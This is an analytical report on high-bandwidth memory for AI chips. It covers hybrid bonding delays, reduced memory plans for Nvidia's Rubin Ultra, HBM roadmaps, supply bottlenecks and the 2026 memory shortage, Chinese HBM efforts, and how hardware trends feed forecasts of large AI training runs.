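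To bond two dies this way, a manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, with the copper pads very slightly below the surrounding glass. The glass surfaces stick when they touch. Heating then makes the copper expand until the pads meet and fuse. The title of Chiang's August article names two of the difficulties: the 300°C heat, which is hard on DRAM, and "dishing", in which polishing hollows the pads so deeply that they may not meet. Engineers have solved these problems for two-layer image sensors and AMD's stacked cache. In a memory stack, a dozen or more such bonds must all work.

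In May 2025, Samsung publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*. SK hynix kept it as a backup to its own solder process. Zafar (2026), in *Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade*, describes how central hybrid bonding had been to expectations for HBM4.

The main argument for hybrid bonding was that it reduces a stack's height, but the HBM4 standard raised the limit on that height from 720 to 775 microns. The extra 55 microns give each layer in a 16-layer stack about 3.4 microns more, enough for manufacturers to keep using solder. The standard came out in April 2025, so the reason to hurry had already weakened when Samsung committed to hybrid bonding a month later.

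The plans then changed as follows:

- In March 2026, industry sources said that SK hynix had placed its first order for hybrid bonding equipment meant for mass production. It was for a single system costing about 20 billion won, or $15 million. One machine is enough to develop a process but far too little to supply the market.
- In early July, Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM*, reported that both companies might take longer than expected. Sources thought the near-term case had weakened, though not the long-term one. Zafar reported that the companies still wanted better cooling and were considering separate parts to carry heat out of the stack as a stopgap.
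- Later that month, TechNews' *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026) reported that Samsung might delay large-scale production to 2029 or 2030, to coincide with Nvidia's Feynman processors.
- On 23 August, SK hynix's Jaesik Lee said that he did not expect the technique to be ready for HBM4E, which leaves HBM5 as the earliest generation.
- Four days later, Chiang reported that cost and the difficulty of controlling the process threatened HBM5 as well.

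HBM4 reached volume production in 2026, so if the report about Samsung is right, the slip will be three to four years. The planned date slipped that far in only 14 months. The report is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's schedule, which has Feynman arriving in 2028. Either Feynman will be late, or its first version will use memory with solder.

Raising the height limit further, as the industry is discussing, would again postpone the need for hybrid bonding. The repeated delays come partly from a sensible preference for the method that already works. They matter more for memory placed on top of a processor, because many simulated designs rely on hybrid bonds to carry heat. Samsung's version of this design, zHBM, would put HBM directly above an AI accelerator. Samsung expects products in 2029 or later (Wang, 2026, *Samsung eyes zHBM products from 2029 as heat remains key hurdle*).

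### Rubin Ultra

Capacity can fall short of a roadmap even when the taller stacks exist. In March 2025, Nvidia announced that Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, would have four large processor dies and 16 stacks of HBM4E in one package. The stacks would hold a terabyte in total, or 64 gigabytes each, which requires sixteen 32-gigabit dies per stack.

By 2026, reports described the plan as 12-high. Wccftech relayed a Taiwanese report that Nvidia would also return to two processor dies per package and join two packages on a board. In August, 권 (2026) reported in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* that Nvidia had tested at least three versions with different amounts of memory, some with 192 or 256 gigabytes. The possible reasons included a memory shortage and doubts about the yield of 12-high HBM4E.

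These two capacities match a package with eight 8-high stacks, which would hold 256 gigabytes with 32-gigabit dies and 192 gigabytes with the 24-gigabit dies of today's HBM4. Nvidia has not published the layouts, so the last three rows of the table are a reconstruction.

| Version | Stacks | Layers | Capacity per stack | Capacity per package | Capacity per processor die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
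| Rubin, on sale | 8 | 12 | 36 GB | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| Rubin Ultra, announced 2025 | 16 | 16 | 64 GB | 1,024 GB | 256 GB |
| Two dies, 12-high HBM4E | 8 | 12 | 48 GB | 384 GB | 192 GB |
| Two dies, 8-high HBM4E | 8 | 8 | 32 GB | 256 GB | 128 GB |
| Two dies, 8-high HBM4 | 8 | 8 | 24 GB | 192 GB | 96 GB |

The new package has half as many processor dies, so comparing whole packages exaggerates the cut in memory. Per die, the smaller samples have 38 to 50% of the memory announced in 2025, and less than the Rubin GPUs that Nvidia already sells. A 200-billion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers would no longer fit on the 192-gigabyte version. On the 256-gigabyte version, it would leave 56 gigabytes for users' caches, compared with 88 on Rubin.

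Later reports also describe a shift toward 8-high stacks. In late August, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK hynix for more 8-high stacks for the current Rubin too, for more flexibility with heat, packaging yield and supply. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported the same shift for Rubin Ultra. *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026) reported that by the end of October the two memory makers were aiming to begin volume shipments of 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, while Nvidia was still reassessing Rubin Ultra's memory.

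Shorter stacks may not reduce bandwidth, because they keep all their connections. Nvidia could halve the capacity and still exceed the bandwidth in its 2025 plan, which came to about 2 terabytes per second for each stack and 8 for each processor die. Eight HBM4 stacks at Rubin's present speed would give each of two dies 9.6 terabytes per second, even in the smallest version. HBM4E should be faster. *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported 4 terabytes per second for a 12-high, 48-gigabyte stack, which would come to 16 for each processor die.

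### KAIST's roadmap to 2038

The second roadmap from Kim's laboratory, a research projection published in 2025, runs from HBM4 to HBM8.

| Generation | Year | Connections | Rate (Gb/s) | Bandwidth | Layers | Capacity | Power per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 | 2 TB/s | 12–16 | 36–48 GB | 75 W |
| HBM5 | 2029 | 4,096 | 8 | 4 TB/s | 16 | 80 GB | 100 W |
| HBM6 | 2032 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 TB/s | 16–20 | 96–120 GB | 120 W |
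| HBM7 | 2035 | 8,192 | 24 | 24 TB/s | 20–24 | 160–192 GB | 160 W |
| HBM8 | 2038 | 16,384 | 32 | 64 TB/s | 20–24 | 200–240 GB | 180 W |

Over the roadmap's 12 years, bandwidth rises 32-fold, as the number of connections grows eightfold and the data rate of each grows fourfold. Bandwidth therefore grows 33% a year, doubling every 2.4 years. The largest capacity rises fivefold, from 48 to 240 gigabytes, or 14% a year. Most of that increase comes from denser dies, since the tallest stack grows only from 16 to 24 layers. Both growth rates almost exactly match those of the stacks sold between 2020 and 2026, so the roadmap continues the recent trend despite its exotic technology.

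The bandwidth growth is not even. It averages 26% a year until 2032 and 41% a year afterwards, and the faster part depends on the least proven methods:

- HBM5 still uses solder, but relies on immersion cooling, in which the whole package sits in liquid. Data centres already cool some servers this way, though the newest Nvidia systems pump liquid through metal plates instead.
- HBM6 needs direct copper bonding in stacks of up to 20 layers, which no company yet makes in volume.
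- HBM7 and HBM8 need coolant flowing through the package itself, which laboratories have demonstrated but accelerator makers have not put on sale.

The power figures are the hardest to believe. Dividing power by data rate gives 4.6 picojoules per bit for HBM4 and 0.34 for HBM8, a 13-fold improvement. In the *RPU* study's model of present technology, sending a bit through a TSV takes about 0.15 picojoules per layer, so 0.34 picojoules would move it through about two of the HBM8 stack's 20 or more layers. The small experimental design in that study used 1.45 picojoules per bit. At that rate, an HBM8 stack moving 64 terabytes per second would draw about 760 watts instead of the forecast 180. The last step, to HBM8, therefore needs a different way of moving data inside the stack, as well as better cooling.

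The laboratory's second roadmap was more cautious than its first about how the stacks would be built. The first gave HBM5 24 layers and liquid channels, and the second moved both to HBM7. Samsung promised hybrid bonding for HBM4 in the year the second roadmap appeared. The roadmap put it two generations later, in 2032, which now looks closer to the truth.

The KAIST roadmap's bandwidth figures may again be too low. In June 2026, SK hynix previewed an HBM4E stack with the bandwidth that the roadmap forecasts for HBM5 in 2029. If the stack keeps HBM4's 2,048 connections, each must run at 16 gigabits per second, a rate the roadmap does not reach until 2032. However, a preview is weaker evidence than a shipped product, and the memory for Rubin fell short of its announced speed.

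### Whether bandwidth is easier to forecast

An error above 1 again means that the forecast was too high.

| Forecast | Value forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teralab's first roadmap: HBM3 bandwidth | 512 GB/s | 819 GB/s (standard), 670 (H100) | 0.6–0.8 |
| Nvidia, March 2025: Rubin bandwidth | 13 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 0.7 |
| Nvidia, January 2026: Rubin bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 1.1 |
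| KAIST, 2025: HBM4 bandwidth per stack | 2 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 0.8 |
| ITRS, 2009: DRAM layers by 2015 | 8–16 | 4 | 2–4 |
| Kim's law, from 2016: HBM layers in 2026 | 128 | 12 | 11 |
| Nvidia, 2025: Rubin Ultra capacity per processor die | 256 GB | 96–192 GB under consideration | 1.3–2.7 |

All four bandwidth forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual figure, and three were too low. Comparing them with the layer forecasts is somewhat unfair, because the bandwidth forecasts looked only one generation ahead, while the layer forecasts covered six to ten years. Two of the bandwidth forecasts also came from Nvidia, which was designing the product.

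A fairer test is to extend past trends over equal periods. Among stacks sold from 2015 to 2020, bandwidth grew 3.2-fold. At that rate it would have reached about 1,640 gigabytes per second in 2026, or 0.7 times the actual figure. Capacity grew 16-fold over the same period and would have reached about 450 gigabytes, or 12 times the actual figure. Starting from 2016 avoids the unusually small dies of the first HBM, but the capacity forecast is still 3.6 times the actual figure, compared with 0.6 times for bandwidth. Bandwidth was therefore easier to forecast than capacity, even with the same simple method.

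One likely reason is that engineers can raise bandwidth in several ways. HBM makers relied on faster connections for a decade and then doubled the number of connections. Processor makers can also add stacks. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* gives 19.6 terabytes per second for AMD's MI455X, slightly more than Rubin now has. AMD uses twelve stacks, each slower than the eight in Nvidia's Rubin. If one method is late, the others can make up for it. A forecast of total bandwidth can therefore be right even if it is wrong about the method, while a forecast of a particular technology, such as hybrid bonding or a 1-micron TSV, is wrong if that technology is late.

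Memory makers have fewer ways to increase capacity. Capacity depends on DRAM density, which now improves slowly, and on the number of layers, and customers will give up extra layers that are expensive or hard to cool.

Bandwidth forecasts could become less reliable if power runs short, because faster connections, more connections and more stacks all use more power. A stack delivering 4 terabytes per second draws about 100 watts at about 3.1 picojoules per bit, the lowest estimate for HBM4. Doubling its bandwidth again would take about 200 watts unless engineers also cut the energy per bit.

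## What has limited the number of AI chips

A roadmap lists the best chip that manufacturers expect to make in a given year. The scarcest input limits how many of those chips developers can buy. Every leading AI chip needs a processor die from an advanced factory, several stacks of HBM, and packaging to join them. Packaging was the scarcest of these in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM has been the scarcest since then.

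### Epoch AI's estimate of supply

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply of each part went to four designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The companies don't publish these figures, so Epoch worked backwards from sales:

1. It estimated how many chips of each type the designers sold, mostly by dividing revenue by an estimated average price.
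2. It added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock, using the inventories in their annual reports.
3. It converted chips into parts, using each chip's die size and memory capacity and allowing for losses in manufacturing.
4. It divided the result by the world supply of each part at the time the chips needed it.

A factory makes the processor die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before it ships. Adjusting for this lag matters because supply was growing quickly. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from roughly 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 a year later, which comes to 645,000 wafers for 2025. Epoch counted from eight weeks earlier and got 580,000 to 625,000.

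| Part | Basis for the supply estimate | Supply for chips made in 2025 | Used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm) | TSMC's revenue, estimated wafer prices and TSMC's 90% market share | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| HBM | Micron's statements about the size of the market | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | Outside estimates of TSMC's capacity | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

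Prices, yields and delays were uncertain, so Epoch gave each a range with a most likely value. It then drew a random value from each range, calculated the shares, and repeated this many times. Epoch reports the median and an interval that contains 90% of the results.

The interval covers only the uncertainty Epoch put into the ranges. Unit sales and yields are inferred, and an error in either affects the shares. Epoch also had to assume that the raw materials in Nvidia's inventory were mainly HBM. It left out any parts that Google and Amazon had in stock, so those two companies' use is probably a little higher than estimated.

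The contrast between the parts is more reliable than any one figure, because an error in unit sales changes all three shares by the same proportion. If the designers had sold 20% fewer chips than Epoch estimated, their share of HBM would fall from 90% to 72%, and their share of logic wafers from 12% to about 10%.

HBM and CoWoS appear to be scarce because prices are rising and makers have sold out. The high share bought by the largest designers of AI chips does not prove a shortage, since HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI and these designers would buy most of the supply even if it were plentiful. Their low share of logic production is more informative, because the same factories also make chips for phones and PCs. AI chip designers could therefore get more wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new plant.

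Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives the shares by quarter. The four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded production. Their share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025, and they used almost the entire supply in the second half. It rose partly because US export controls had ended most Chinese purchases, and partly because the designers were making more chips with more memory in each. Epoch expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit in the next few years, as chips such as Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

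### Memory's share of the cost

Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and the logic die stayed at 13 to 14%. The components cost much less than customers pay for the chip.

If only the cost of HBM is uncertain, the first figure ranges from 48% to 56% and the last from 60% to 67%. If every part's cost is at an unfavourable extreme, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap. The rise is still likely to be real, because an error in the price of packaging, for example, would probably shift both quarters' figures in the same direction.

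The four designers' total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. If HBM was slightly over half of the 2024 total, the designers spent about $32 billion on it in 2025, roughly the size of the whole HBM market in Epoch's supply study. The two figures use some of the same price estimates, so they aren't independent.

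### Total memory bandwidth

AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equal to that of about 21 million H100s or 3.6 million Rubin GPUs. Epoch AI found that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year.

Epoch AI multiplied each quarter's shipments by the memory bandwidth of each chip. Nvidia's reports combined the H100 with the H200, which has faster memory, so Epoch AI estimated the mix by fitting an S-shaped curve to six pieces of public evidence, such as reports of when the H200 entered mass production. Its estimates of growth in total bandwidth ranged from 4.0 to 4.5 times a year, depending on which versions of the chips it assumed. The total leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq, and it includes chips that owners have not yet installed or have since retired.

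Most of this growth came from making more stacks. Bandwidth per stack grew by only about 34% a year, so the number of stacks must have roughly tripled every year for total bandwidth to grow 4.1-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher bandwidth per stack contributed only about a fifth of the growth, and this is the only part that an HBM roadmap covers.

Growth has since slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This rate covers new sales rather than a running total, and arithmetic rather than bandwidth, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, but it is a better guide to current production. Over short periods, the number of chips still matters more than improvements in their design. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter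 of 2026 to the third by shipping 65% more chips, each about 20% more powerful on average.

### Why HBM production grows slowly

HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary memory. SK hynix's HBM3 stores only 54% as much per square millimetre as its DDR4. The company's HBM3E yield is about 70%, according to sources cited in Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*. If ordinary memory has a 90% yield, a working gigabyte of HBM takes about 2.4 times as much wafer area. A manufacturer that switches wafers from ordinary memory to HBM therefore gets only about 4 GB of HBM for every 10 GB of ordinary memory it gives up.

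Losses compound with each layer, and tall stacks can have even lower yields than the simple formula predicts. Patel and colleagues explain that a slight tilt may be acceptable in one layer, but several can ruin a stack. They consider the wafers an even bigger problem than the stacking, because the TSVs have to carry enough power to the upper layers. Samsung had the lowest yields of the three main makers in 2025. Its failed HBM used up wafers that could have become ordinary memory, which raised prices for everyone.

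A factory for ordinary DRAM can switch to HBM, but it needs extra machines for the TSVs and the bumps. TSV equipment is the main bottleneck, so the industry now measures a firm's HBM capacity by how many wafers its TSV equipment can process. Some of the equipment for HBM comes from very few suppliers. Until late 2024, SK hynix bought all its HBM bonding machines from the Korean company Hanmi. After SK hynix placed a large order with a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers in April 2025. Patel and colleagues thought that without them, SK hynix could have become unable to ship its main products within weeks or months. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers came back.

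Converting factories only moves memory from one use to another. To make more for both uses, manufacturers need new clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they process wafers. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says a new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start up. Micron is building two in Idaho, neither of which is expected to open before 2027. TechInsights analyst Mike Howard notes in the summary of a talk for the trade association SEMI that delivery times for the machines add to the delay.

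Three firms make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures that Popa cites. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Memory makers have the money to expand. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, or about $62 billion, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about twice the 40 trillion won that the company planned as its minimum spending on capacity for the whole year. Customers have also reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes part of the shortage to deliberate restraint by the large producers, which are putting profit ahead of volume. Their caution is understandable, because memory makers have lost heavily from overbuilding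 before.

### The shortage in 2026

Data centres were on course to use 50% to 70% of all the memory chips made in 2026, according to estimates in CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. That share includes ordinary server memory as well as HBM. A few buyers account for much of the demand. OpenAI reportedly reached agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, though its actual purchases may be lower.

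The makers' statements about the following years became steadily more definite:

- In July, SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage and that it would last until 2030 (Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).
- In August, industry sources said that manufacturers had finished much of their negotiation over who would get their 2027 output (Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*).
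- On 1 October, Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*, reported that Micron had committed most of its 2027 supply.
- On 28 October, SK hynix said that long-term agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Schoon (2026), in *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*, reported that the company described itself as sold out through 2029.
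- At the end of November, Faisal (2026), in *AI Ate the Memory Market*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Samsung had sold its 2027 supply of HBM and that Micron had presold at least $150 billion of memory.

By "sold out", SK hynix probably means that it has promised or allocated some of its output without a long-term agreement, since its two statements in October are hard to reconcile if customers have signed contracts for everything. The signed contracts are the better evidence of demand. Makers also benefit when customers expect scarcity, because those customers commit earlier and pay more.

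Buyers of phones and computers have borne much of the cost. DRAM can make up 30% of the cost of the parts in consumer electronics, so doubling its price can raise that cost by 30%. Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15 to 20% going into 2026, and in June Apple's Tim Cook called the situation "unsustainable" when explaining Apple's higher prices. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reported that graphics cards have become more expensive too. According to CSIS, some analysts expected shipments of PCs and laptops to fall in 2026.

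When memory is scarce, AI chip designers can use less of it per chip. The 8-high stacks that Nvidia has considered for Rubin Ultra contain a third fewer memory dies than 12-high ones, so the same supply of dies would equip 50% more processors. The number of chips can then rise even though each has less memory than its roadmap planned.

### Export controls and Chinese HBM

The United States tightened its controls on HBM sales to China in December 2024. Patel and colleagues describe the rule as a ban on HBM stacks sold on their own. Manufacturers could still sell finished chips containing HBM if the chips stayed below limits on arithmetic speed.

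Chinese buyers first stockpiled HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone, worth about $1.4 billion. That would be enough for 875,000 processors with eight stacks each. After that, supply depended on unofficial channels. In 2025, some Chinese buyers were importing packages that contained HBM and removing the stacks for reuse. By October 2026, HBM from unofficial sources could cost several times the normal price, according to the people Popa cites. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese firms had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%.

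The rules on finished chips have since loosened. Epoch AI notes that a January 2026 US rule allows exports of H200s to China, up to half the number sold in the United States. Bloomberg reported that these exports could reach a million chips. Each H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, so China could receive up to 6 million stacks, nearly as many as Samsung shipped in that last month. The controls therefore hold back companies that design AI chips in China more than companies that only want to use the chips.

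ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest memory maker and the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10% of global revenue. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the capacity of its TSV equipment to match Micron's by the end of that year. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November 2026 that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

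CXMT has nevertheless made progress. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E. In October, two people told Reuters that only 20 to 30% of the chips worked and that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. At a yield of 25%, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK hynix to make the same number of working chips.

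The gap between CXMT's 25% yield and SK hynix's 70% could close faster than it appears. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, those yields would correspond to about 84% and 96% per layer. Improving to 90% per layer would raise CXMT's yield to 43%. Some of the losses must come from the wafers themselves, so actual yields won't follow this calculation exactly.

Huawei has its own HBM programme. In 2025 its partners were XMC, which made the wafers, and SJSemi, which packaged them, both at research scale. Both companies are on a US list that restricts their purchases of American equipment. Huawei now ships its own HBM, according to Downing, but has not named the source, so outsiders can't easily tell how many chips it will be able to equip.

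### Whether the shortage will last

The memory business has long been cyclical. High prices lead every maker to build plants at once, the plants open at about the same time, and prices collapse. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, expects the danger of a glut to come when the new factories start up. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also mentions the risk of overcapacity.

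Several analysts who accept this view have given dates. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, Hwang (2026) names 2028 as the likely turning point, when a new group of plants begins to raise output. Wang (2026) reported similar worries among investors in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly as early as 2027, and thinks the market may pull back in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). Its 2027 forecast contradicts SK hynix's.

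Investment has already ended one bottleneck, in packaging. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity almost fivefold, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025. But a packaging line is easier to build than a DRAM plant, and TSMC did not have to take capacity from another product in short supply.

The case for a lasting limit rests on HBM being different from ordinary memory, whose makers compete on price because their products are interchangeable. Most HBM is not a commodity like this, and TechInsights' *The HBM race* argues that this makes the market less cyclical, though still cyclical. Long contracts give makers more certainty, at least while customers honour them. Demand may also grow with supply. Patel and colleagues observe that whenever chips gain memory, developers soon fill it with larger models that handle more text.

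Memory makers can also divert only a limited amount of memory from other products. Suppose sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, memory bandwidth grows at the same rate, and each stack gets 34% faster every year. The number of stacks must then grow 1.9-fold a year. If data centres' need for all kinds of memory grew at that rate, starting at 50 to 70% of world output, they would need the entire output within 7 to 13 months. Designers can reduce the need by putting less memory in each chip, but growth at this pace would still require many new plants.

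On this evidence, the memory shortage looks more like part of a long cycle than a permanent limit. None of its causes is a physical barrier, and with SK hynix's profit margin at about 80%, the incentive to build more plants is very strong. But few decisions made now can increase the memory supply before about 2028, because until then it depends largely on plants already under construction.

AI companies could also cause a memory glut by cutting their spending. Memory would then become cheap while the number of new AI chips fell. By late October, SK hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, as investors worried about slow data centre construction and poor returns on AI.

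## What hardware roadmaps say about the timing of large training runs

To turn hardware trends into dates for AI, forecasters usually estimate how much computing a certain kind of AI needs, project how quickly computing will become cheaper or more plentiful, and find the year when that much computing becomes affordable or available. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra projected the price of computing, and Epoch AI projected its supply, but none of them took a date from a table of stack heights or core counts.

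### Forecasts from the price of computing

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion.

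Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the check is weak.

Moravec then estimated the year in which $1,000 would buy 100 trillion instructions per second. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Extending this trend gave a date in the 2020s. He discussed quantum dots and single-molecule switches only as reasons to think the trend would continue.

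The hardware arrived roughly when predicted. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, released in 2022, comes close to 100 trillion operations per second and cost about $875 in 1998 dollars. This comparison favors the prediction, because the price excludes the rest of the computer and the card reaches that speed only on highly parallel programs.

Moravec was further off about spending. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, so AI research would have to wait for cheap machines. AI companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run, because millions of people can use the resulting model. He did foresee part of this, expecting factories to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the results. Three months on such a machine would come to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Known training runs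 passed that size in late 2021, according to a list from Epoch AI.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used the same method but estimated that imitating the brain's functions would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that by about 2020. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, still reached less than a hundredth of that speed.

Of these forecasters, Kurzweil relied most on three-dimensional chips. He expected flat silicon chips to stop improving and three-dimensional molecular computing to replace them, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. He used this to argue that the price curve would continue, but he didn't use a number of layers to calculate his dates. Manufacturers have since stacked memory in large volumes, but most processors are still flat and all the important ones are still silicon.

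Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated the computing needed to train AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing needed to run a model rather than train one. Cotra's lowest estimate was about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the computation a human brain does while growing up. Her highest was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, for all the brains in our evolutionary history. She weighted the estimates and projected the price of computing, the largest budget for a training run and the efficiency of algorithms. This gave an even chance of such AI by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to about 2040.

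Her hardware assumptions have held up well. She estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, expected that amount to double every two and a half years, and supposed that the largest run would cost about $1 billion in 2025. Together, these imply a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The agreement is partly luck, since the most expensive runs still cost less than $1 billion.

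The weak point of her forecast is the computing requirement. Her estimates of it span 17 powers of ten, and at the recent growth rate, training runs take about 1.6 years to grow tenfold, so a three-year error about hardware matters much less than choosing the wrong requirement.

### A forecast from production plans

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI left aside what AI would need and asked how large a training run the world could support by the end of the decade. It estimated a separate limit for each input:

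| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible. It expected power to run short first and chips second.

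The chip estimate depends on packaging and HBM, which Epoch AI identified as the main constraints on making more GPUs. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and one analyst firm expected HBM output to grow 45% a year. Epoch AI allowed for the number of GPU dies to grow 30 to 100% a year. It assumed that one developer would own 10 to 40% of the chips, use about 80% of those for training, and train for two to nine months. The middle of the resulting range was 100 million H100-equivalents and a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

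Epoch AI therefore included HBM in its calculation as a production volume, and did not need to know how many layers a stack would have or how manufacturers would bond them. Its central estimate of chip supply would also allow a training run 4.5 times as large as the one it thought likely, so chip production could fall well short of that estimate without becoming the tightest limit.

Production has since grown near the top of the assumed range. TSMC's packaging capacity rose by about 87% in 2025. By Micron's estimates, which Epoch AI used in its study of supply, the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, partly because prices rose. Under the 2024 assumptions, new computing capacity would grow 1.8- to 2.8-fold a year if chips also got 1.4 times as fast every year. It has actually grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026),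 in *The Epoch Brief*.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* later gave a slightly lower figure of about 10²⁹ FLOP for training runs on clusters costing more than $100 billion.

### The largest runs so far

| Year | Model | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 2022 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
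| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |

Our World in Data reported in December 2026, using Epoch AI's database, that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The forecast for 2030 is on course so far. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2024. At fourfold growth a year, that figure would reach about 8 × 10²⁶ by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

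However, the record for training computation grows unevenly. GPT-6 Astra used less than twice as much computation as Grok 4 had 14 months earlier, whereas fourfold annual growth would have meant five times as much. A trend based on any two record holders can therefore mislead.

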